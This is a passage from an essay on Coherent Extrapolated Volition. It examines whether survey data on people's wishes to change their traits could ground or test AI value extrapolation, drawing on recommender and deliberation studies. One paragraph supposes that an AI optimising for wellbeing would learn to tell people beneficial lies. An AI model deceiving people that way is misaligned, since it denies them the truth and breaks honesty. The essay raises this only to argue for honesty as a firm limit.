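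Edelman and colleagues regard meta-preferences as a makeshift fix for preference rankings. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Asking what she would prefer to prefer helps little unless we already know which influences to discount, which a ranking doesn't show. Armstrong's method has this problem in the case of the closeted man. His strong wish to stop desiring men would reduce the weight the method gives that desire, although Armstrong could at least try to correct the belief behind the wish.

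But a strict definition of value can exclude people's wishes to change. If Ruth wants to be calmer so that she can sleep, her wish is instrumental, and the moral graph's filter would remove it. It would also remove the wishes of many students in Ackerman's survey, who wanted to change for the sake of confidence or happiness. The filter could still keep the happiness they hoped for, but not their wish to be different.

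Wishes to change have a clearer place in what Edelman and colleagues call "value-stewardship agents", AI assistants that would help people work out what they care about. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, the assistant might ask whether she meant enjoying physical activity or improving her test results. A more ambitious version would help people develop their moral views. Edelman and colleagues leave some questions open, including how to tell such help from subtle manipulation.

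### Doubts about a common endpoint

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for people's underlying wants. *A theory of appropriateness* (2024) rejects the search for a hidden common goal and emphasises that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. For example, Ruth may lie to a client about an invoice but never lie to her sister. She may have no deeper policy on honesty for an AI to discover, only different habits with different people. Her wishes about herself would still be relevant, though. If she came to dislike being less honest at work than with her sister, an AI that had learned only what was normal in each setting would miss that.

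In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) treat CEV as a forerunner of their proposal that AI should actively help people to flourish. They don't assume that people's ideas of flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint, and they are more interested in the AI systems that many different people use now than in a single superintelligence that shapes the future.

This is less of a departure from Yudkowsky than it may seem, since he allows that humanity may not want anything coherent. The bigger difference is that the person would choose which wishes the AI acts on. Laukkonen and colleagues say users could permit an AI to help them act more in keeping with their "higher-order goals". Ruth could ask an assistant to nag her about the gym, and it wouldn't have to predict what an improved Ruth would think. But the assistant can use only the wishes she has thought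 to express. She has never considered whether she should be more honest, so she wouldn't ask for help with that. And if she tells it on a Tuesday evening to stop nagging her, it has to decide whether to follow that request or her earlier one.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes replacing extrapolated wants with fixed standards. People can read a standard and argue about it in advance, which they can't do with the opinions of a hypothetical, extrapolated person. Fixed standards also give some protection if people turn out to want something terrible.

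Yudkowsky objects to giving an AI a fixed list of principles because people care about hundreds of things, and an AI with ten principles would disregard the rest. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. He also asks what he would advise terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He wouldn't want them to build their own principles into it, so he thinks he shouldn't build in his.

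But the plan for what to do if most people turn out to be selfish brings back a fixed standard. Arbital suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to approve the result for everyone. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. This standard would apply even to people who didn't wish to be kinder.

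## Can self-change data serve as a basis for extrapolation?

CEV depends on knowing who people wish they were, and psychologists have asked thousands of people how they would like to be different. It is tempting to put the two together. An AI could look up what Ruth said about her own traits, imagine her with those wishes granted, and work out what that Ruth would want. Anyone who proposed this would have to defend something like the following premises:

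1. A change goal reports a wish about one's own desires.
2. The person would keep the wish if she were better informed.
3. The wish has authority over what she wants now.
4. Granting such wishes again and again leads to a settled result.
5. Different people's results agree enough for an AI to act on them.

The nearest existing proposals start from other data. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, wants systems like YouTube's recommender to serve what people would prefer to prefer. For example, someone may prefer a cat video but wish he preferred a mathematics video. Hoang calls the task of working out such wishes "volition learning" and thinks researchers have neglected it. He suggests treating what people say when asked as better evidence of these wishes than what they do. On that assumption, surveys of change goals should be good evidence, since they consist entirely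 of such answers.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose measuring the "will of humanity". They imagine a table with a row for every person and a column for every statement about the future, such as "Humans no longer eat animals". Each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants after deliberating. "I am calmer than I was" could be a column.

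### Wishes that are means to something else

Many change goals, such as Ruth's wish to be calmer, are not wishes about desires. A bigger problem for an AI is that people often want a trait for the sake of something else. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner found that people tended to want strengths that might supply what they lacked. In their German-speaking sample, those who most wanted to be more hopeful tended to be less optimistic (*r* = −.30) and less satisfied with their lives (−.22). Those who most wanted more zest tended to be less engaged in their daily activities (−.24).

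If someone wants a trait only as a means to an end, an AI can serve that end without changing the person. Suppose Ruth wants to be calmer before meetings so that she can sleep, and only one client frightens her. If a colleague took over that client, Ruth would sleep and might no longer care about having a calmer personality. Now suppose an AI had extrapolated her values by imagining a calmer Ruth and asking that version how the world should be. It would have relied on a version of Ruth that she wanted to become only so that she could sleep.

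The end people seek through self-change may also be quite concrete. *What Do People Want?* analyses over a million choices that 3,358 people made between 126 aspects of well-being. They put the most weight on aspects such as their family's well-being, financial security and health. Theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction relative to these. An AI could help someone with a debt or a sick parent without changing anyone's personality.

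A defender can reply that CEV never required the wish to be about a desire. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to be rid of his hatred of Steve, which is a feeling, and this matters because the hatred drives what he wants. The defender could therefore limit the first premise to the claim that granting a change goal would change what the person wants. That is plausible for Ruth, who may be turning down larger clients because they make her nervous.

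But with this repair, the AI also counts the side effects of a change as things the person wants. Ruth asked to be calmer so that she could sleep. If the calmer Ruth also wants larger clients and longer hours, the AI will treat these as part of what Ruth really wants, even though they aren't why she wanted to be calm.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking people whether they would still want the trait if something else gave them the benefit they expect from it. Konya and colleagues similarly distinguish the "terminal" parts of a person's will, the things she wants for their own sake, from the "instrumental" parts, the things she wants as means, and would generally give priority to the terminal parts. A father who wants to be more patient with his children, whether or not it makes him happier, would pass this test, but many of the students who wanted to change to gain confidence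 or happiness probably would not.

### A man who thinks he is honest

A wish that depends on a prediction may disappear when the prediction turns out to be wrong. Better information can also create new wishes.

Suppose Daniel, a letting agent, rates his honesty 4.5 out of 5, which is exactly how honest he wants to be, but his true level is 3.5. If a researcher asks whether he wants to change, he will say no because he thinks he is already as honest as he wants to be. His wish to change is the difference between the level he wants and the level he thinks he has, so it is 0 now and will be a full point once he learns the truth.

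An AI that applies CEV's clauses in turn will therefore get a different Daniel depending on where it starts.

| Order of the steps | Wish the AI finds when it comes to grant it | Honesty of the improved Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Grant his wishes, then correct his beliefs | 0 | 3.5, and he now minds |
| Correct his beliefs, then grant his wishes | 1 | 4.5 |

The two Daniels might disagree about whether an AI assistant should tell tenants about damp that the landlord would rather not mention. Going through the clauses a second time would fix this case, because Daniel would still have his new wish and the AI could grant it. A second pass might not help the closeted man, who may not want his attraction to men back once the AI has removed it.

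There is some evidence that information has this effect. The low interest in honesty-humility that Thielmann and de Vries found no longer stood out once people had received feedback on their personalities. But Daniel might instead decide that 3.5 is honest enough, since it has given him a good reputation and a clear conscience. In *What's In It for Me?*, Berman says that people tend to compare themselves with the worst examples of bad behaviour and conclude that they aren't so bad. The news won't bother Daniel if he only expects himself to be more honest than the worst agents in town.

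Daniel might also refuse to believe it. Leach and Iyer argue that wanting to think well of ourselves can stop us from accepting evidence that we have fallen short of our own standards. CEV avoids this problem by stipulating that the improved Daniel knows the truth. The AI would then consult a man who accepts something the real Daniel would dispute, perhaps for years. In Yudkowsky's terms, this adds distance to the extrapolation.

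An AI that optimised only for Daniel's happiness might have a reason not to tell him. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that inflated views of their own abilities help people stay motivated and feel well. A system that optimised for good outcomes would therefore learn to tell people beneficial lies. To prevent this, Kazeev and Phan would make honesty a limit on what the AI may do, rather than one benefit to weigh against others. In Daniel's case, the two premises conflict. If the AI treats change goals as means to feeling better, and Daniel already feels fine, it has no reason to give him the information that would show what he really wants.

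It is also unclear who could tell the AI that the true figure is 3.5. The people who rated Gander and Wagner's participants were mostly their partners, and had known them for about 21 years on average. Even so, their ratings of a participant's honesty correlated about as weakly with his self-rated honesty (*r* = .17) as with his self-rated modesty (.18). An AI with access to Daniel's emails could count his false statements, but somebody would still have to decide whether "the flat gets plenty of light" is one of them.

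The honesty example relies on the hope that people's wish to become more moral is weak mainly because they flatter themselves, and that learning the truth would strengthen it. The answers from Sun and Goodwin's informants are evidence against this. The informants had less reason to flatter the participants than the participants themselves did, yet they also cared less about changing the participants' moral traits than their other traits. If self-flattery were the main cause, the informants' priorities should have differed noticeably from the participants'.

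One can reply that friends flatter each other too, and that the informants said how they wanted a friend to change, not what the friend would want if he knew the facts. Gander and Wagner's English-language sample also gives the hope a little support. Among people with similar levels of each strength, the happier ones wished more strongly to become more honest, humble and prudent. The German-speaking sample didn't show this pattern, but perhaps people think more about honesty when they have fewer other worries. The truth would probably make some people like Daniel want to be more honest, but many of them would still care more about being calmer.

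In Daniel's case, the information corrected a belief but did not change his ideal. Konya and colleagues interpret CEV in general as this kind of error correction. As an example of a misinformed wish, they describe someone who opposes a tax law because she wrongly thinks it will raise her taxes.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online forum post, argues that knowledge changes people's ultimate aims as well. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief might, with a different upbringing, have been a vegetarian mathematician. The post denies that either set of aims is what he "really" wants. One commenter replies that many of these aims are only means, and that someone can go from feeding his tribe to proving theorems without his priorities fundamentally changing. This is hard to believe of someone who has come to think that killing animals is wrong,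 though it may be true of some mathematicians. If the hunter's moral views would change in this way, a survey of his current change goals, which might include steadier hands, would be a poor guide to what he would want if he were better informed.

### Wanting a trait without wanting it assumed

A person's wish to change doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether reflective wishes have authority over other desires. But researchers could use the surveys to ask people whether an AI that plans on their behalf should assume they have already changed, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper checks which desires Fred wants counted. For example, a man who wants to be more sociable may not want the AI to find him a house with five flatmates.

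A defender of the argument could also give the wish less authority, treating it as one consideration among several, much as Armstrong uses people's wishes about their preferences to adjust weights. This is more believable, but it gives up some of what the argument was meant to deliver. The AI would be consulting Ruth as she is, with a bit more weight on some of her desires than on others, rather than the person she wishes she were.

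Kazeev and Phan don't think people's wishes should be the final standard, even after they are improved. They object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its only standard of correctness is what people would want. They propose an AI that tries to solve people's problems competently, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values could determine the answers to questions those limits leave open, such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

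They also note that users say honesty is among the things they value most in an AI. This is a problem for trying to learn what people want from AI by studying how they want to change, because the same people may have little wish to become more honest themselves. If an AI used people's change goals to model improved versions of its users, and took its standard of honesty from those versions, that standard could be lower than the one users already ask of it.

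### Granting the wish again and again

Once the AI has imagined Ruth as the person she wishes she were, that person may want to change herself too. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* predicts that improved people would "wish to think even faster" and then become different people again. A commenter replies that under CEV the AI asks the improved Ruth what the present Ruth should want, rather than what she wants for herself, just as people can recommend a film they don't want to see again. This is a fair answer to part of the objection, but the AI still has to decide which improved Ruth to ask.

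A toy model, invented for this report, illustrates what the answer could depend on. Let *x* be someone's level of a trait, from 1 to 5, and let *a* − *bx* be the change they want. Here *a* is the change they would want if their current level had no effect, and *b* is how much that change falls with each one-point rise in the trait. In each round, the AI makes half the change they want, so the new level is *x* + (*a* − *bx*)/2, kept between 1 and 5.

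Suppose first that *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.4. The wish is zero at level 4, where 0.4*x* = 1.6. Someone at 2.5 wants 0.6 more, gets 0.3, and moves to 2.8. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so everyone approaches 4, including people who start above it.

If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, everyone wants 0.3 more, whatever their level, and gains 0.15 per round until they reach 5. They stop there only because the scale ends, and would still ask for 0.3 more.

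Finally, suppose *a* = −0.6 and *b* = −0.2. The wish is again zero at one level, now 3, but people above 3 want more and people below it want less. Each round increases their distance from 3 by a tenth, until they reach the ends of the scale.

| Rule | Starting level | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.6, *b* = 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.98 |
| | 3.5 | 3.60 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
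| *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0 | 2.5 | 2.65 | 3.25 | 5 |
| | 3.5 | 3.65 | 4.25 | 5 |
| *a* = −0.6, *b* = −0.2 | 2.5 | 2.45 | 2.19 | 1 |
| | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 5 |

After one round, a person who began at 3.5 is between 3.55 and 3.65 under all three rules, and a bad night's sleep could easily hide a difference that small. The 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* correspond to one round at most, so even a successful study of this kind provides little evidence about the twentieth. Small measurement errors also matter a great deal under the last rule, because two people who start at 2.9 and 3.1 finish at opposite ends of the scale after 32 rounds, and no personality questionnaire is accurate enough to distinguish them reliably.

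The compensatory pattern in the surveys means that *b* is positive for extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness and most character strengths. Across Gander and Wagner's 24 strengths, the correlation between people's levels and their wishes averaged −.26 in one sample and −.14 in the other. If wishes and levels vary equally from person to person, these correspond to a *b* of 0.26 and 0.14, so the pull towards a settled level would be weaker than in the model. Unhealthy traits can also have a positive *b*. Rufino and colleagues found that students high in such traits generally wanted less of them, which would pull their levels down.

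For openness, honesty-humility, narcissism and psychopathy, *b* is close to zero, at least in the studies that Gander and Wagner review. The value of *a* then determines whether people would drift up, drift down or stay where they are. Most people want at least a little more of desirable traits, so they would drift up on those traits.

Spirituality and Machiavellianism have a negative *b*. But the model's last rule exaggerates what would happen with spirituality, because people with little of it seldom want more and usually don't want less either. Setting both *a* and *b* to −0.2 is more realistic. The wish is then zero at level 1 and positive at every higher level, so people at 1 stay there, while someone who starts at 2 reaches the top in 15 rounds. Eventually everyone is either very devout or completely uninterested.

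All these values of *b* come from comparing different people, so they can't show how one person's wishes would develop. Suppose Ruth is at 2 for calmness and wants 0.8 more, a second person is at 3 and wants 0.4 more, and a third is at 4 and wants no change. Their answers fit the first rule perfectly. Perhaps anyone who becomes calmer wants less further change, in which case Ruth will approach 4 and be content. Or Ruth may always want to be 0.8 calmer than she is. She would then reach 5 in the eighth round and still be dissatisfied, while the third person stayed at 4. A survey that asked each of them once would get the same answers in both cases.

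A little evidence comes from following the same people over time. A positive *b* would explain why students' goals faded in Hudson and Fraley's experiments, but those students changed only slightly, over a few months.

Age is harder to interpret. Older people tend to have slightly weaker change goals, and Gander and Wagner offer two explanations. People may have partly succeeded in becoming who they wanted to be (in the model, a rise in *x*), or they may have come to accept themselves as they are (a fall in *a*). However, the wish to be more prudent and more forgiving was somewhat stronger among older people, perhaps because different stages of life call for different traits.

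Happiness may change *b*. In both of Gander and Wagner's samples, unhappy people concentrated more than happier people on the strengths they lacked. In the English-language sample, happier people with a lot of strengths overall even tended to want more change. So if granting Ruth's wishes made her happier, the pull towards a settled level might weaken with every round. This is again a comparison between different people, but it is a reason to doubt that *a* and *b* would stay fixed while everything else about a person changed.

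Even a settled result might not be a good one. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* criticises processes whose stopping rule refers to the process itself, including reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and judgements fit together and she sees no reason to revise them. In Ruth's case, the process would stop when the latest version of Ruth was content with herself, so an AI could end it in one round by making her content to be anxious.

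Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, or all to the same one. He suggests that the system could survey the possibilities and see whether one stands out as best. A more modest reply is to stop after a round or two, when the choice of rule makes little difference and the real Ruth would still recognise the improved Ruth. But the designers then have to choose where to stop, and they can't justify the choice by saying that Ruth's wishes had settled.

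### Agreeing about traits and agreeing about the world

People largely agree about how they would like to change. Gander and Wagner's samples came from different countries and took part for different reasons, but participants in each ranked the 24 strengths by how much they wanted them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of .86). People agree less about whether to try to change, since the share of students trying varied widely across the countries Baranski and colleagues surveyed.

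But CEV needs people to agree about what to do with the world, and they can agree about traits without agreeing about that. Konya and colleagues imagine one person who wants Alice to marry Bob and another who wants Bob to marry Carol. Alice, Bob and Carol could all become calmer, kinder and better organised, and the two wishes would still conflict. Some popular changes, such as becoming more persistent, might even make such conflicts worse, because neither woman would give up.

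Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go far enough to find things that people now regard as normal but would be horrified by. Wishes for more of a trait that one's own society approves of are unlikely to reveal such things. For example, a slaveholder two centuries ago could have wished to be calmer, more industrious and more patient with his children, and if an AI had granted all these wishes, he would still have been a slaveholder.

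People can also want the same things for the world while wanting different traits for themselves. A shy librarian and a loud salesman may each be happy as they are and not want to be like the other, but both want clean water and don't want an AI to kill them. Any agreement that CEV finds may therefore depend very little on the clause about being the people we wished we were.

One reply is that CEV doesn't need much agreement. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) calls it a mistake to think that an aligned AI would require or produce universal agreement on everything. *A theory of appropriateness* doesn't find CEV useful, but it discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their morality on each other. They end up sharing a rule about leaving each other alone,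 and can still disagree about God.

An AI might be able to act on a rule like that, but change goals would do little to produce it, because the traits most likely to help, such as forgiveness, humility and fairness, are among those people least want to increase.

Measuring directly what everyone wants would avoid relying on traits, but it has its own problems. Konya and colleagues calculate what it would take to fill in their table if every person on Earth contributed one statement. At ten seconds per answer, if everyone did nothing else for a full year, they would fill 0.04% of the cells, and filling the whole table would take more than 30 lifetimes. An AI would therefore have to predict nearly all the answers. Konya and colleagues also leave open how to turn the table into a single decision when people disagree.

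They also hold that a person's will shows only in deliberate, voluntary actions whose effect on the future everyone understands, such as voting in an election. An ordinary trait questionnaire doesn't meet this standard because nothing depends on the answers. Gander and Wagner's study of German speakers comes closer, since about a third of the participants went on to train one of the strengths they had most wanted to increase, but their answers affected only an eight-week course. People might answer more carefully, or quite differently, if they thought an AI would use their answers to help shape the future.

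*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is more sceptical, describing the collective will as "a profoundly indeterminate object" that people can approximate only with fictions. Tools for measuring it produce patterns that depend on the context, each showing one of many plausible pictures of the public. The surveys of change goals give this view some support, because Ackerman found that the share of people who want to change depends heavily on the wording. Two AI systems using differently worded questions could start from very different descriptions of who the same students wished they were.

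### A starting estimate and a limit on assumptions

More modestly, change goals could give an AI a first guess about someone it knows nothing about. Hoang thinks an ideal account of what people want is probably out of reach, and would settle for one good enough to avoid catastrophic outcomes. He also wants algorithms to account for their uncertainty about people's better selves. An AI could start by assuming that a new user would probably like to be calmer and more productive but is probably not trying to become more honest, and then check with her.

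The AI's first guess about what a user wants should be tentative. *What Do People Want?* found that what people valued varied widely within demographic groups but not between them, so knowing a user's age or sex would help very little. How well people's lives were going explained a significant part of the variation. Asking Ruth how she has been sleeping would therefore help the AI more than looking up what 34-year-old women usually want.

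The surveys may be more useful for limiting what designers can assume. Suppose a designer's model of improved humanity is far more compassionate than people are now. The extra compassion might come from what people already wish for themselves, from what they would learn, from growing up together, or from the designer. Present wishes could account for some of it, but people want compassion less than they want many other things, so the designer would have to justify the rest in some other way. Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolating volition "seeks out the light in human nature" but added that he wasn't sure about this part, and the surveys give good reason for that doubt.

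The same limit protects people who don't want to change. An AI may have grounds to think that a particular man would want to be more outgoing if he knew how much he would enjoy it, but it isn't enough that most people want to be more outgoing. If he says he is happy being quiet, and no particular fact would change his mind, the AI should assume he would still want to be quiet.

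## Can self-change data test an extrapolation method?

A record of how people want to change themselves could show that an AI has extrapolated their values badly, even if the extrapolation shouldn't be based on those goals. Suppose an AI predicts in January that Ruth will stop wanting to be calmer once she learns that one client causes most of her bad nights. If she learns this in March and still wants to be calmer in June, the prediction was wrong.

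We can test an extrapolation method on Ruth's wish without assuming that the wish has some authority over her other desires, which we would have to assume if we built on it. Her answer in June might be shallow or copied from her friends, but an AI that claims to know how her wishes respond to information should still predict it better than a stranger could.

Researchers can use self-change data to test only part of an extrapolation. They can't interview someone who knows everything and has become who they wish to be, but they can interview people who have learned one new thing, changed a little or lived another six months. The AI also has to state beforehand what it predicts and under which conditions. Otherwise its designers can explain away any wrong prediction by saying that the person didn't learn or reflect enough.

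### Predicting what people would ideally read

In the closest existing experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), 898 people first looked at social media posts about 52 news articles. They rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers, who included Wheeler from the studies of desired attitudes, then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten of the articles from their reading and saving answers for the other 42.

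For people new to the models, the predictions were off by about 25 points on average. The article a model ranked first was among the person's own top three of the ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

A harder test compares the model with recommending the same article to everybody. The article with the highest average ideal rating scored 65.1, while the articles the model picked for each person averaged 68.3, so personalizing the recommendations added about three points. For actual preferences, it added more than six, raising the average from 52.5 to 59.1. Perhaps people's ideals are more alike than their actual preferences because they have absorbed similar views about what they should read.

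In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts. Each was then randomly assigned one of three recommendations from the set of ten articles: the one the models predicted they would actually want most, the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, or one picked at random. The two personalised recommendations were often the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they differed. A typical "ideal" recommendation was an article of personal finance tips, and a typical "actual" one was about a paternity scandal. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had said they would prefer a random one.

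| Outcome (1 to 7 unless stated) | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

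Ten of the eleven predictions that Khambatta and colleagues published in advance came true. This is good evidence that a model can estimate people's ideals well enough for them to notice, and that what people choose and enjoy can differ from what they later think was good for them.

It is weaker evidence that knowing each person's own ideals made the difference, because the main experiment had no group in which everyone received the same worthy article. An article of finance tips may leave most people feeling better off than one about a paternity scandal, whatever their ideals. In the training data, choosing one article for everyone did nearly as well as choosing one for each person.

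The experiment also covered only one article and a few minutes of reading, and nobody checked whether the people who felt better off had managed their money better by the following month. Most importantly for CEV, the models estimated ideals that people could already have stated if asked. They did not extrapolate what anyone would want after learning something or becoming a different sort of person.

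### Whether clicks can reveal a second-order desire

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses Frankfurt's distinction to argue that feeds built on clicks and viewing time can't follow what people want to want. A man watches a video for twelve seconds. He may like such videos, or he may think they waste his time and wish the feed would stop showing them. He may be watching because he hates the video, or his wife may have started talking to him. The platform records twelve seconds in each case and will probably show him more such videos.

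The news experiment qualifies this argument. Its models were trained on other people's reading, saving and stated ideals, and could then predict a new person's ideals from what she read and saved. So behaviour can be some evidence of a second-order desire once researchers have asked enough people what they would ideally want. But the training answers were about reading and saving, which people presumably think about more than they do a twelve-second pause.

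Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. But they don't recommend replacing behaviour with stated preferences altogether, because people often can't explain why they prefer what they do. A test of extrapolation should therefore record both what people do and what they say about it, and look closely at people for whom the two differ.

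### Recent trials of feeds and assistants

Newer studies have followed people for longer than one article, but usually with far fewer participants. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos. Users tell the extension what they want to see more or less of, and it adjusts the feed. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, users wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in the extension's feeds, compared with 20.3% for a version that left users to take the initiative.

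But Compass also tracks what people watch, suggests preferences to them, and then fits the feed to the preferences they accept. People who had the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others hardly ever did. The match may have improved partly because the feed moved towards what people wanted, and partly because people accepted the system's description of what they wanted.

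In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked 20 young Americans to put together an ideal news feed. Participants thought their feeds were more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. However, they were choosing for an invented person, so the study is better evidence of what they thought would be good for somebody else than of what they wanted for themselves.

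A much larger trial shows that researchers could run such a test for months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in a sample of 9,386 for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers mainly wanted to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and their algorithms reduced it very slightly (by about 0.03 standard deviations). People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Researchers could use the same method to tune each person's feed to that person's own ideals instead, then ask at the end whether people still had those ideals.

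Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, tested behaviour-change apps with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. A fifth of them received an ordinary tracking app. For everyone else, a language model wrote an app on the spot, based on the person's goal. In a crossed design, half of these people had an app that also drew on their answers about what motivates them, and half could ask for up to three revisions.

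None of the generated apps did better than the ordinary one on the outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, such as satisfaction and the intention to change. Among people who couldn't revise their app, those whose app drew on their answers felt more strongly that it was theirs (3.49 versus 2.88 on a five-point scale), but this comparison was exploratory. The option to revise made no detectable difference. People who asked for the most revisions were the least satisfied, possibly because their first version had been poor.

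The trial lasted a single session, so it can't show whether anybody used the app afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether the app fitted who people were and deliberately did not ask who they wished to become. They suspect that people who design their own app predict their future selves badly, because they underestimate how much immediate enjoyment will matter once they have to keep using it. This would be easy to test by asking an AI and the user separately which of two apps the user will still be opening in a month.

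A four-week trial with 54 people bears more directly on Ruth's wish to feel like exercising. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared an exercise app with an AI coach to the same app without one. Both groups became more active, with no clear advantage for those with the coach. But people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more and believing more strongly that it did them good. Someone like Ruth might welcome that result more than extra activity. The trial was small and exploratory, though, and nobody had predicted which participants would come to enjoy exercise.

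Invented people can't replace these participants. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with what she would prefer now. Each scenario includes a label identifying her genuine goal. An AI that sides with that goal has followed the label, but nobody can ask an invented user a year later whether the label was right.

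### Predicting someone's change goals months later

The simplest test needs only two surveys. People fill in the Change Big Five Inventory in January and again in July. Between the surveys, the AI uses each person's January answers, along with an interview or diary if there is one, to predict their July answers. Someone else keeps the predictions sealed.

The simplest baseline predicts that people will give the same answers again. A slightly better one adjusts for extreme answers that partly reflect a passing mood. Suppose Ruth's wish for emotional stability averages 1.4 on a scale from −2 to +2, the group's average is 0.8, and earlier surveys show that people's distance from the average typically halves from one survey to the next. The baseline for July is then 1.1. If the AI also predicts 1.1 and explains that Ruth will have grown more accepting of herself, a correct prediction doesn't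 support that explanation, because the baseline gives the same number without it.

It would count against the AI if its errors were no smaller than the baseline's for people whose data it had not been given, or if the people it predicted would change their minds were no more likely to do so than the rest.

This is the least demanding test because it only requires predicting what Ruth will want, not what she would want if she were improved. By July she may be more tired without being any wiser, and an AI could predict her answer correctly just by knowing that tax season exhausts bookkeepers.

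### Predicting who will be glad to have changed

A better test would add a question to a trial like PEACH. Before the program starts, the AI would predict which participants will endorse the change they asked for if they get it. Afterwards, researchers would ask each person who changed, "If you could go back to how you were in January, without any effort, would you?" They would ask again a year later, and they would try hard to reach those who left early, since people who disliked the program's effects would have had the most reason to leave.

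Suppose 90 out of 100 people would not go back. A baseline that predicts "glad" for everybody is then right 90% of the time, but it identifies nobody who regrets the change. A fairer measure is to pick one glad person and one regretful person at random, and check how often the AI had given the glad person a higher probability of being glad. Guessing would get this right half the time.

A simple formula that uses only how much people wanted a change at the start and how much they changed might predict better than chance whether they will endorse it. If the AI can't beat that formula when given the same facts, it has learned nothing more about what people will endorse. Failure would be especially damaging if the AI were most confident of endorsement from people who turned out to want their old selves back.

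The main practical difficulty is sample size. Nobody knows what percentage of the 552 people who finished PEACH regretted changing, but if it was 5%, that would be about 28 people, too few to tell a good method from a fairly good one.

### Predicting which goals better information removes

Researchers can test a small version of CEV's "knew more" clause. They record people's change goals, then give a randomly chosen group information that bears on those goals. A man who wants to be more outgoing might learn how little programs meant to make people more outgoing usually change them, or that his friends already find him good company. The others receive information about something unrelated. In a political experiment described below, the comparison group chatted about travel. Everyone states their goals again immediately afterward and a month later.

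Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the information, so they can only check whether the information has more effect on the people the AI expected it to affect than on others. The figures in this table are invented.

| The AI's prediction | Dropped the goal after relevant information | Dropped the goal after irrelevant information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would drop the goal | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
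| Would keep the goal | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The AI did well here because the information had a larger effect in the first row. If the difference had been 12 points in both rows, the AI would have failed. People in its "would drop" group would still have given up their goals more often, but the AI would only have picked out people with half-hearted goals.

The baseline prediction is that information won't change anybody's goals, and it may be hard to beat. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. In such a poll, a sample of citizens state their opinions, study balanced material, discuss it and state their opinions again. Among those who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the study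 material and 59.2% after three days of discussion.

For each of six language models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the survey records of real respondents. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six. Under all six models, a majority ended up against the reactors, and the closest result was 10 points below the real one. A prediction of no change would have been off by about 2 points. The simulated citizens changed their minds about as much when they couldn't see what the others wrote, so the debates mostly weren't the cause.

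The comparison is a little unfair to the simulations, because the real participants also heard from experts, and each simulated citizen was based on only five facts, such as age and party. The published figures are also totals, which can stay the same while many individuals change sides in opposite directions. But simulating a person, giving the simulation more information and seeing how it answers is a natural way to extrapolate someone's wishes. Here it went wrong even though it covered only a few days and a single question.

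Thielmann and de Vries's study is a promising place to start testing predictions about change goals, because it gave people feedback on their personalities before asking whether they wanted to change their honesty-humility and other traits. A good extrapolation method should predict which people the feedback would affect, and whether it would create a goal or remove one.

### When people approve of whatever has happened

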